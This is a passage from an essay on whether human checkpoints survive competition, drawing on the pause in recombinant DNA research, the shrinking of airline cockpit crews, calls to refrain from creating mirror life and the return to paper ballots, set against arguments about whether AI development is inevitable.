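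Later machines made it easier to give programming back to machinists. Early numerically controlled machines read their instructions from punched tape, which was awkward to change on the shop floor. Computer numerical control put a small computer at the machine, so an operator could correct a program or write a new one there. Some firms let their machinists do this, including an arms factory at Kongsberg in Norway, where the union had a say over new technology. Other firms with similar equipment kept programming in the office, although cheaper computers had made both arrangements practical.

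### Predictions that help themselves come true

If several outcomes are possible, people's expectations can affect which one occurs. Jedlička uses the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run. Customers who believe that a sound bank is about to fail rush to withdraw their money, and their withdrawals cause it to fail.

Something similar can happen to a checkpoint. Suppose that two rival firms each have one. If both keep it, each is better off by an amount *b* than if it had dropped its own, perhaps because customers trust the industry more. If only one keeps it, that firm is worse off by *d* than if it had dropped it too. A firm that thinks its rival will keep the checkpoint with probability *p* should keep its own when

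*pb* > (1 − *p*)*d*, which means *p* > *d*/(*b* + *d*)

If *d* is three times *b*, each firm will keep its checkpoints only if it is more than 75% sure that the other will. If both firms believed a forecast that their rival was as likely as not to drop its checkpoints, both would drop their own. The forecast would then look right, even though both firms would have preferred to keep their checkpoints.

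Expectations can help checkpoints survive only if each firm wants to keep its checkpoint when its rival does. If a firm gains by dropping its checkpoint whatever its rival does, it will drop it even if everyone expects checkpoints to survive. Keeping the checkpoints would then require a rule that binds both firms.

Fisher and Severini see the race for artificial general intelligence this way. They think that admitting how uncertain long-term predictions are would give governments and companies more room to choose.

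*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* looks for this kind of belief in six Senate hearings, at which 21 people testified. Senator Cory Booker and William Dally of NVIDIA both used the image of a genie and a bottle. Sam Altman said OpenAI could either give people time to adjust to the technology or build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once, but he did not list not building the system as an option. Senator Blumenthal, who doubted that a pause would happen, compared AI development to a gold rush.

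The study also finds that company representatives contradicted themselves in testimony, describing AI as unstoppable while warning that strict regulation could stall it. The two claims are compatible if they mean that somebody will build AI regardless, but American rules could stop American firms from being first. That is a claim about what rivals will do, and an agreement among them could in principle change the outcome.

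The hearings are weaker evidence that talk of inevitability changes policy. The study interprets what people said and does not measure whether it affected any law. Blumenthal also kept pursuing regulation despite his doubts about a pause. In September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley published a framework that would have required companies to get a licence before developing the most advanced models. A licence requirement is a kind of checkpoint, so a politician can think AI development is unstoppable and still want it to wait for approval at certain points.

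### Replies to Mechanize

Critics of the essay by Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize reject different premises of its argument. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* rejects nearly all of the essay's premises. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that work for individual users, so each side has a product that fits its theory.

Drago first denies that technologies arrive in a fixed order. Inventors need earlier inventions to build on, but they can still decide what to work on next. As he puts it, "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields." He also questions the comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport. Some historians say this was because the Aztecs lacked suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people can push a cart.

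The example shows that a society can know about a useful device and leave it unused. It is weak evidence of what happens under competition, since the Aztecs' neighbours had no carts either.

Drago next argues that people can steer a technology with large advantages. His main example is renewable energy. For a long time it could not compete with fossil fuels on price, but governments and investors paid to develop it anyway, and it became competitive. This is a useful reply to the argument that people give up a technology only when they have a good substitute, because people can sometimes create the substitute on purpose.

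The solar example suggests that the cost of waiting for a person at a checkpoint can fall. Better displays, clearer summaries or fewer, well-chosen stops could make human review cheaper and so more likely to survive. But someone would have to fund those improvements before they became profitable, as governments did for solar power through decades of subsidies.

Drago also rejects a third premise, that AI which replaces workers will always beat AI which helps them. He expects people who fear for their jobs to pay for tools that keep them useful, and he argues that many such customers would help developers improve those tools faster. He admits he can't guarantee this. Part of his case relied on how badly AI agents performed in 2025, and they have improved a great deal since. He warns that the market for helpful tools could shrink once enough people have lost their incomes, so this part of his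 argument is a reason to act soon rather than to be confident.

Another critic on the internet forum LessWrong argues that separate histories don't converge, because small events and local conditions can send them in different directions. Printers in China, for example, had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it was much less useful there than in Europe because Chinese writing has thousands of characters. In response, a commenter points out that both regions now use digital type, so the difference may have been only a long delay.

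That second LessWrong critic accepts that automation is inevitable but argues that societies can still choose where to introduce it, how fast, and who benefits. Of all the replies, this one needs the fewest assumptions to defend a checkpoint, because the critic accepts Barnett and colleagues' whole account of invention and disputes only what follows for use. Barnett and colleagues concede in their essay that regulating use may be possible.

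### Who gets to choose, and for how long

In 1993 Winner criticized the constructivists for explaining where technologies come from but neglecting what they do to people. He also thought they paid too much attention to the groups in an argument and too little to the wealth and power that kept other groups out of it.

The method is open to this criticism. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, a later guide, advises researchers to find the relevant groups by looking for people who mention the technology in the same way. This search would miss someone who was refused a loan by software they had never heard of, because they wouldn't mention it.

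The best answer is to widen the method. Pinch and Bijker themselves planned a further stage that would connect a technology to the politics and culture around it, but they only sketched it. *The Social Construction of Technology* adds ideas from political economy and the study of organisations to account for structural influences on design. Noble had already done something like this by asking who paid for the machines and who ran the factories. Researchers studying a checkpoint can likewise ask whom the delay protects and whether those people had any say in removing it.

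If the powerful nearly always get the design they want, the outcome may be as predictable as a determinist claims. "People choose" would then mean that a few people choose for everyone else. Human choice would still matter, because voters, courts and unions can sometimes change what the powerful want or can do.

Another objection is that a technology's history can be contested and its outcome still fixed. The bicycle's design took nineteen years of disputes to settle, but most bicycles still have two wheels of similar size, a chain to the rear wheel and air-filled tyres. Different people might well have settled on the same design, because it was both fast and fairly safe. This fits Dafoe's view that determinism holds better over large scales, a view that detailed case studies alone cannot refute, however many there are.

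The history of railways shows that the outcome can also depend on particular decisions and events. Jedlička points out that Britain settled its "gauge war", a dispute over the distance between the rails, through an Act of Parliament in 1846. The Union's victory in the American Civil War helped to spread the same gauge across the United States, which had previously used more than twenty. It was easy to predict that connected railways would adopt a common gauge, but much harder to predict which one. In British trials before the Act, trains on a wider gauge had run faster, but the narrower gauge already had far more track.

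If removing a checkpoint gives each firm an advantage whatever its rivals do, disputes over the details will probably only delay the removal, as they delayed the modern bicycle. But if firms mainly need to follow the same practice as each other, an early decision to keep the checkpoint could last as long as railway gauges have, even if a faster arrangement exists.

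## Recombinant DNA research: a pause and its gradual lifting

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, such as a frog gene and a small loop of DNA from a bacterium. When they put the combined loop back into a bacterium, the cell copies the frog gene along with its own DNA each time it divides.

In 1974, some of the biologists who had developed recombinant DNA techniques asked everyone to stop using them for certain experiments. Biologists compete to publish first, so a laboratory that waited risked losing a discovery to one that didn't.

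### The letter and the Asilomar meeting

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* traces the concern about recombinant DNA to an experiment by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist. It involved DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some newborn laboratory animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that this DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that biologists grow in the laboratory and that also lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be certain that his staff were safe, so he put the experiment on hold. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where they worked.

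In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They asked only for careful thought before anyone did the same with ordinary animal DNA. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Cohen and Boyer were among the eleven scientists who signed the letter.

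Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's history. This claim is hard to confirm because nobody was inspecting laboratories, though a published experiment of either type would have been easy to spot.

In February 1975, about 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) said that precautions should match the estimated risk, start strict and change as knowledge improved. Some experiments would still have to wait, including those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

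The meeting also popularised the cheaper precaution of using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. If these bacteria proved reliable, researchers could do some experiments in simpler facilities.

### What the NIH rules required

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, set up a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that first met the day after Asilomar ended. The NIH released its guidelines in June 1976. As Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains, they barred six classes of experiment:

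- using DNA from the more dangerous disease-causing microbes or from certain tumour viruses
- deliberately copying genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum
- making plant diseases more severe or able to infect more species
- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment
- giving microbes drug resistance that they don't acquire naturally, if this could make a drug less useful
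- growing more than 10 litres of organisms known to make harmful products, unless the committee granted an exception

All other experiments required both physical containment, rated from P1 to P4, and biological containment, rated from EK1 to EK3. P1 meant ordinary good laboratory practice. In a P3 laboratory, air flowed inwards to make microbes less likely to drift out, and in P4 scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. EK1 meant using a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which rarely settles in the gut. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the strain until no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required animal tests to confirm this.

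The required combination depended on where the DNA came from. For experiments that put a mixture of DNA fragments into *E. coli*, Singer gives these levels, among others:

| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that naturally swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |
| Harmless plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Frogs, fish and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
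| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Monkeys and other primates | P3, or P4 | EK3 with P3, or EK2 with P4 |

Experiments with primate DNA required the strictest containment because it was the most likely to contain viruses or genes that could harm people. If researchers purified a fragment to 99% and had evidence that it was harmless, they could go down one level on either scale. By January 1977, nobody had submitted an EK3 strain for approval, so experiments with mixed fragments of adult primate DNA were possible only in the few P4 laboratories.

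A scientist estimated the hazard and chose the precautions, a committee at the university certified the facilities, and the experts who reviewed the grant application for the NIH checked the scientist's judgment. These experts read a written plan in their own field, so the checkpoint was human-legible. The national committee didn't have to approve most experiments individually, but it handled unresolved disagreements and assessed each weakened strain before anyone could use it as EK2 or EK3.

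This arrangement added little delay. Scientists already had to wait for grant decisions, and one decision about a strain applied to every laboratory that used it. For many universities, building a P3 laboratory was probably a bigger burden than the review.

### The moratorium in Cambridge

Harvard's plan for a special laboratory brought the dispute to Cambridge, Massachusetts. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5–4 in July 1976 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the council later extended the moratorium by three months.

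The council also set up a review board of seven residents, including a nurse, a physician, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983), none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand, and they heard more than 75 hours of testimony. Cambridge Day reports that they met twice a week for four months and operated like a jury.

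The board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some local additions. Laboratories had to prepare a safety manual and train their workers, and technicians had to be represented on the university committees. In February 1977, the council adopted the rules unanimously. The Harvard Crimson reported that Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, voted for them. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board's work.

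Harvard did lose a researcher because of the moratorium. Tom Maniatis, a young assistant professor, moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor in New York because of the controversy, according to Gizmodo Australia, and went on to develop important techniques for isolating genes. His move fits the competition argument, which holds that researchers will leave a city that imposes a delay others don't. But Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could hardly move, and Cambridge kept its extra rules after the moratorium ended. Several other cities, along with New York State and Maryland, also made the NIH guidelines binding.

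### How long the delay lasted and why the rules relaxed

The general pause lasted about seven months, from the letter to Asilomar. The NIH guidelines took another sixteen months, but during that time scientists could work under the Asilomar recommendations. Much of the work with animal viruses had to wait longer because it required weakened bacteria still being developed. The NIH had approved the first of these by January 1977.

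The main evidence for relaxing the rules came from a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Experts there agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. The NIH took eighteen months to act on this. It published proposals, held hearings, sent a revised version to more than 2,500 people and issued new guidelines in December 1978. These lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted some. After that, anyone could propose a change, and the NIH revised the rules about every three months.

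According to Talbot, who worked at the NIH, scientists had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories by 1983 without any demonstrated harm. A clean record under strict precautions can't show that the precautions were unnecessary, but the record stayed clean as the NIH relaxed them in stages, which is better evidence that the early estimates of risk were too high. The Falmouth finding was about K-12, so it was weaker evidence about other organisms.

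As experience grew, the NIH reduced national review by exempting more experiments and requiring prior approval for fewer of the rest. In *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996), the NIH proposed to abolish the national committee and leave approval of gene therapy experiments to the Food and Drug Administration. The committee still existed under the NIH (2002) guidelines, which required national review or approval for only a few kinds of work, such as copying genes for extremely potent toxins and putting recombinant DNA into people.

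Local review remained as a checkpoint after most case-by-case review at the national level had ended. Nearly four decades after the first guidelines, university committees still had to approve certain experiments, and Tennessee Tech's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2014) told researchers that compliance was mandatory at every institution with NIH funding for recombinant DNA research.

### Why scientists held back

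Few people could do these experiments in 1974, and some of the leading researchers had signed the letter. A scientist who ignored it would have faced them at conferences and in grant reviews. Once the guidelines were in force, the NIH could also withhold funding. Congress never had to settle the matter, and none of the 16 bills on recombinant DNA introduced in 1977 reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

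Laboratories also had little to lose by waiting. The Asilomar statement noted that nobody had yet found a practical application, so a laboratory that paused for seven months might lose a discovery but had no market to lose. The pause applied to everyone, so complying put no laboratory at a disadvantage. The letter would have been much harder to follow if a rival company had been ready to sell insulin from bacteria in 1974.

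Companies developed such products within a few years. No national law required them to follow the guidelines, but several asked the NIH to approve production in volumes above 10 litres, including of human insulin and growth hormone. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their safety committees with the NIH. This comes close to a checkpoint that competitors kept voluntarily, which would count against the claim that checkpoints disappear unless rivals coordinate.

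The example is imperfect, though. Talbot doesn't say how many companies stayed away. Those that took part had reason to fear a federal law if they refused, and some were in places where the guidelines were binding. The rules they accepted also became less strict almost every three months.

### Who decided, and what they left out

Critics of Asilomar argue that the scientists reduced a broad public question to laboratory safety and then answered it themselves. The documents largely support this criticism. Scientists wrote the letter, organised the meeting and originally filled all 14 seats on the NIH committee. The Asilomar statement covers containment in great detail but has only a few sentences on large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture. It doesn't discuss biological weapons or whether people should alter human heredity.

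The narrow agenda probably helped the scientists agree in four days. It also made the pause easier to end, because safety experiments could settle a question about escaping bacteria but not whether society wanted genetic engineering.

The Cambridge board's review partly answers the critics. Seven outsiders reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists, so the scientists' self-interest may not have badly distorted their judgment of the risk. But the council had also treated the matter mainly as a public health question. Later, when the research was already under way, the NIH expanded its own committee to 25 members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

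### The call not to build mirror life

Biologists are now attempting a longer restraint, on the creation of mirror bacteria. Proteins in nature consist almost entirely of "left-handed" building blocks, while the sugars in DNA are "right-handed". In a mirror bacterium, both would be reversed. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria evolved to recognise the normal forms, so they might fail to stop it.

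In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this danger in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They said nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders should refuse to support such work.

Conditions resemble those of 1974 in several ways. The field is small. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some of the signatories had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and that several US funders have ruled out paying for it. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), the benefits would be few. Mirror bacteria could manufacture mirror molecules for medicines, but chemists may be able to make enough without them. If so, no company gives up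 much by holding back.

The important difference is how the restraint could end. Biologists relaxed the recombinant DNA rules as they learned from low-risk experiments, but the most direct test of whether a mirror bacterium is dangerous would be to make one, which is what the signatories want to prevent.

It is also harder to decide where to stop. Useful research on mirror molecules and on building ordinary cells from scratch could together make mirror life easier to create. WHO notes that some scientists would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes a warning from the UN's scientific advisers that further progress could widen the range of people able to try to create mirror life.

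As of 2026, nobody is known to be building a mirror organism. WHO expects it to be at least a decade before anyone can, and Ireland reports estimates of 10 to 30 years. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay from December 2024, put the ability decades away but set aside the possibility that AI would speed up biology. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), one scientist said the threat wasn't serious because nobody had come close to making such an organism. That is an argument about timing, and holding back requires the least sacrifice while the technology is still distant.

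Support for the call has spread beyond biologists, but it has produced few firm commitments. The US security non-profit NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association agreed in a joint statement that such organisms should never be created (NTI, 2026). The UK government has promised to work on identifying and reducing the risks, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is still developing recommendations. In August, the research organisation RAND described a gap between recognition of the problem and any concerted effort to govern it, according to Society Speaks' *Mirror Biology Research* (2026).

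Supporters of the competition view can point out that the recombinant DNA pause was short, that it came before there was anything to sell, and that most national review later disappeared. Supporters of the view that people choose can reply that the rules were relaxed because evidence of safety grew, and that local review survived long after an industry formed around the technique. Mirror life would be a harder test of both views if a company or state found a strong reason to build it.

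## Airline cockpits: from five crew members to two

In the early 1950s, an airliner crossing an ocean could have five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. Today two pilots do the work of all five. Airlines, unlike the biologists of 1974, were already running a business when they argued about safety, and they saved a salary with each job they removed.

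Most of these people had their own jobs to do and didn't review each other's work. A crew can't stop an aircraft in mid-air to wait for approval. The human-paced checkpoint in a cockpit is the cross-check, in which one pilot makes or proposes a change, such as a new altitude, and the other confirms it. A larger crew could do more cross-checks and had more people who might notice a mistake.

### How three jobs disappeared

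The radio operator sent and received Morse code. Once voice radio worked reliably over long distances, pilots could talk to the ground themselves. The navigator worked out the aircraft's position from the stars, radio signals, and its speed and heading. Doppler radar took over some of this work. From about 1970 many airlines used inertial navigation, in which a computer uses measurements of acceleration to calculate how far the aircraft has moved from a known starting point. The flight engineer watched the fuel, engines, electrical supply and cabin pressure on a large panel of dials. Automatic controls gradually took over most routine adjustments, and by the early 1980s computer screens could alert the two pilots to a fault.

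As crews shrank, some work that people could understand disappeared. A pilot could follow a navigator's pencil lines on a chart, but nobody on board can redo an inertial computer's calculations. Pilots instead compare its result with a second computer or a radio beacon.

American airline crews grew before they shrank. *Report of The President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces the crew rules back to 1931, when most airliners flew with one pilot and only larger ones needed a copilot. From 1933, two pilots were the norm. In 1947, after a series of accidents to four-engined aircraft, President Truman ordered an inquiry. The next year, regulators required a flight engineer on every airliner with a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds.

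Most airlines and manufacturers had opposed adding a third crew member. The exceptions were Lockheed, which had designed its Constellation for a crew of three, and Eastern and TWA, which had committed to that aircraft. They were going to pay for a flight engineer anyway, and the rule meant their rivals had to pay for one too.

In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a workload test. Manufacturers now had to show that the crew they proposed was large enough to fly the aircraft safely. The FAA approved the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

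The 737 then came close to being a test of the argument from competition, because some airlines flew it with three crew members and others with two. In 1970 arbitrators gave United's pilots a third crew member for the length of their next contract, and Western, Wien and Frontier followed. A year later, an arbitrator let Aloha use two because it flew in good weather and light traffic. Frontier's pilots gave up the third crew member in 1976. Wien's went on strike in 1977 when the company cut the crew to two, and in 1979 a presidential board persuaded both sides to accept the cut. That left only United and Western flying the 737 with three.

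Without a rule that bound every airline, two of the four kept the third crew member for less than a decade. Federal regulators still controlled fares and routes for most of that time, which should have made the extra salary easier to afford. But the airlines may also have dropped the third crew member because two people were enough to fly a 737.

### The 1981 task force

In August 1980 the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a new version of the DC-9, to fly with two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a US union, objected. President Reagan gave three people 120 days to review the decision and advise on the next generation of airliners. The three were John McLucas, who had run both the FAA and the Air Force; Fred Drinkwater, who headed aircraft operations at a NASA research centre; and Howard Leaf, an Air Force general.

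Most supporters of a third crew member accepted that two-person aircraft were safe. They argued that a third person added a margin of safety by taking on work when the pilots were busiest, looking out for other aircraft, and covering for a pilot who fell ill. They thought automated systems were less reliable than manufacturers claimed and often created work. They also criticised the FAA's tests for using test pilots instead of ordinary airline pilots and for not measuring mental workload. ALPA conceded that a third person might one day be unnecessary.

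Manufacturers, airlines and many pilots replied that two-person crews had at least as good a safety record as three-person crews. They said automation had cut the workload so far that a third person could become bored and distract the others. If calls from the airline or trouble in the cabin interrupted the pilots, they argued, those interruptions should be kept out of the cockpit.

The task force held ten days of hearings, rode in cockpits, watched simulator demonstrations and recruited experts, many from NASA and the Air Force. Each accident study it received supported the side that had produced it. Boeing found that jets with two-person crews had the better accident record. R. K. Hinz of Western Airlines objected to how Boeing had chosen which accidents to count, used official findings of cause instead, and found lower accident rates with three-person crews.

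The choice of measure also affected the safety comparison. In 1980, two-person aircraft made up about 24% of the US scheduled fleet but 42% of passenger departures, so each made roughly 2.3 times as many departures as a three-person aircraft. Take-off and landing are the most dangerous parts of a flight, so two-person aircraft compare better on accidents per departure than on accidents per hour. The two groups also differed in design and routes. McLucas and colleagues noted that accident rates had fallen as two-person jets spread, but warned that one had not necessarily caused the other.

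They concluded unanimously that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety didn't justify adding a third. They thought the same might be true of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, with relief crews on very long flights. They also recommended protecting pilots from distractions and putting airline pilots on the FAA's certification teams. Western manufacturers designed their later airliners for two pilots, and the flight engineer's job disappeared as airlines retired older aircraft.

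The task force could draw on about fifteen years of flights by jets with two-person crews, which regulators had allowed since 1965. Nobody has a comparable record for large airliners with one pilot.

### Why two pilots remain

Airlines can't currently fly with only one pilot. European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any turbojet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. British legislation requires two on public transport aircraft above 5,700 kilograms, according to *Single-pilot airline operations*. These rules are separate from certification, so even if a manufacturer built an airliner that one person could manage, an airline would still need a second pilot.

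A second pilot can also catch errors and take over from a colleague who collapses. Suppose each pilot has a one-in-a-million chance of sudden incapacitation during a given stretch of flight, and that these events are independent. The chance that every pilot at the controls is incapacitated is then

*q*^*n*, where *q* = 10⁻⁶ and *n* is the number of pilots

If pilots are incapacitated independently, the chance of losing all of them is 10⁻¹⁸ with three pilots, 10⁻¹² with two and 10⁻⁶ with one. The first two are negligible, so going from two pilots to one reduces safety far more than going from three to two. Real risks are not fully independent, since fumes or a loss of cabin pressure can affect everyone, but a lone pilot still has no backup at the controls.

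Emergencies also create too much work for one person to do comfortably. A pilot who smells burning may have to switch off systems one at a time to find the source, perhaps while wearing an oxygen mask and goggles. Somebody must also fly the aircraft, choose an airport, check its weather and enter the new route. Two pilots can divide these tasks.

### One pilot during the cruise

Between 2019 and 2022, Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for approval to have only one pilot in the cockpit during the cruise, according to Travel Tomorrow. The other pilot could rest elsewhere, but both would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing. Airlines already let a pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, and very long flights carry extra pilots so that two can stay at the controls while others sleep. Under the proposal, long flights would need fewer pilots.

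EASA commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as current practice. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on research literature, industry interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. One experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, studied fatigue, boredom and grogginess after waking. The other, in an A350 simulator, tested normal flight and failures. The solo stretch lasted 150 minutes, including time for the resting pilot to wake up and be briefed.

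Several problems emerged:

- **Detecting incapacitation.** In an older simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could recognise as wide a range of signs as reliably.
- **Sleep.** In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo stretch, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Earlier research found that a pilot who has just woken can be impaired for up to 35 minutes.
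- **Cross-checking.** One solo pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned.
- **Loss of cabin pressure.** At 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds in which they can still act usefully. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask in that time.
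- **Toilet breaks.** Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between breaks on average, which is less than the length of the solo stretch.

Some results were more favorable to the proposal. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period, but the pilot who had been resting was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. The A320 experiment also had few participants.

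Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety, which is a weaker claim than that solo cruising is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some planned safety systems, and EASA notes that the study used current cockpits as its reference. The burden of proof had also shifted. In 1981 the FAA had already approved the aircraft, so the unions had to explain what a third crew member would add, whereas in 2025 the supporters of a smaller crew had to show that it would not reduce safety.

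The study expected no savings because it assumed that limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same. If regulators relaxed those limits so that two pilots could fly routes that now need three, airlines would save the cost of one pilot on each of those flights.

### The least practised person takes over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this kind of supervision is difficult. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. Those people usually have to watch the machine and take over when it fails, often in situations the designers couldn't solve.

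Automation makes people worse at both taking over a process and monitoring it. Skills fade without use, and rarely needed knowledge is harder to recall. Someone who takes over suddenly must also work out what the process has just been doing, which a person already controlling it would know. Bainbridge observed that plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Monitoring is also hard, because even a motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. The better the automation, the less practice people get, so Bainbridge thought the most successful systems might need the most investment in training.

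The solo pilot in the EASA study had to watch for far longer than half an hour. Pilots reported boredom throughout, which is similar to the approval fatigue of people who click through an AI agent's requests. The resting pilot faced the other problem Bainbridge described and would have to understand an unfamiliar situation soon after waking. Crews in the experiment said they found it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest.

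Bainbridge's argument doesn't by itself justify a second pilot, because two people watching the same autopilot both get out of practice, and airlines already use simulators to keep their skills up. A second pilot adds another chance that someone will notice a problem, and can help with the work once someone does. The boredom of an underused crew member, which was a reason to remove the third person in 1981, is now a reason not to leave one person alone.

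### What regulators have done since

Goytia reported in January 2025 that EASA had postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (*EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). After the study, EASA said its rulemaking would concentrate on new cockpit technology for crews of two. None of the 12 new rulemaking tasks in EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) concerns smaller crews. Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) that in September 2026 the agency was working towards specific requirements for AI systems in aviation.

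This could still lead to a smaller crew. EASA wants systems that monitor pilots' alertness, detect incapacitation and reduce workload, and says they might eventually support new ways of operating. Two-pilot flights would provide evidence of how well these systems work, much as the two-person jets of the 1960s did for the 1981 decision.

American regulators have restored a second pilot on some business jets. The FAA had allowed specially trained pilots to fly alone in certain Cessna Citations that normally required two pilots. In September 2026 it withdrew those exemptions, citing safety concerns and widespread failure to follow their terms, according to *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026). The policy was 40 years old, and the change affected about 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026).

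According to a summary published with Godlewski's article, single-pilot Citation flights had twice the accident rate of two-pilot flights, and some training providers had falsified records. The higher rate may therefore partly reflect bad training, and it is weak evidence about airline pilots in newer aircraft. The decision does show that regulators can require a second pilot again decades after letting operators fly without one.

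### Safety, unions, passengers and rules

Union power can't fully explain why airliners still have a second pilot, because ALPA also fought to keep the third crew member and lost. Today's campaign does have wider support. In October 2024 unions representing nearly 16.5 million transport workers resolved to oppose smaller crews, according to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, and in December 2026 their federation joined the pilots' campaign. But the pilots also have a stronger case than in 1981. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, cites EASA's finding in its argument to the UN's aviation body.

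Passenger trust may matter, but the evidence is thin. The president of ALPA, a pilots' union with an interest in keeping two pilots in the cockpit, says passengers won't accept just one. Passengers kept flying after airlines eliminated the flight engineer, though few probably knew the job existed. A lone pilot would be easier to understand and to fear, especially after an accident.

No airline can undercut its rivals by flying with one pilot, because the rules requiring two apply to every airline. But equal application doesn't explain why the rules survive, since the 80,000-pound rule also applied to all American airlines and the FAA abolished it after 17 years. The difference seems to be the safety evidence. Regulators came to believe that two people could do the work of three, but nobody has yet convinced them that one pilot is enough. Until the evidence settles that question, the rule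 prevents airlines from switching to one pilot to compete.

The loss of three cockpit jobs suggests that competition drives the removal of human checkpoints, as does the 737's third crew position, which began to disappear when only some airlines had to pay for it. But regulators have kept the second pilot despite decades of better automation and a clear motive to cut costs, which suggests that people can choose to keep a checkpoint. If monitoring systems become as good as a human colleague, whether the second pilot's job survives will depend on whether anyone values it for reasons beyond safety.

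## Voting: the return to paper ballots

Election offices have reasons to replace people with machines, even though they don't lose business to faster rivals as airlines do. Counting by hand keeps thousands of people working late into the night, and some of them make mistakes. From the 1990s to the mid-2000s, the Netherlands, Germany and the United States let voters use machines that kept no paper record. The Netherlands and Germany have since returned to paper, and the United States has almost completely done so.

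### What a paperless machine leaves behind

On a paperless machine, the voter presses a button or touches a screen, and the machine stores the choice in its memory. When the polls close, it adds up the stored votes and prints a total. In the other common method, the voter marks a paper ballot by hand and feeds it into a scanner. The scanner also produces a total within minutes, but the ballot drops into a box, where people can read it later.

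If a paperless machine stores a vote for the wrong candidate, nobody can discover the error from the machine's records. The Dutch machines could not recount votes and could only print the same total again, according to the Election Process Advisory Commission's *Voting with confidence* (2007). Banks also rely on computers, but they can trace and correct mistakes because they record who made each payment. The commission pointed out that election officials can't record who cast each vote, because that would destroy the secrecy of the ballot.

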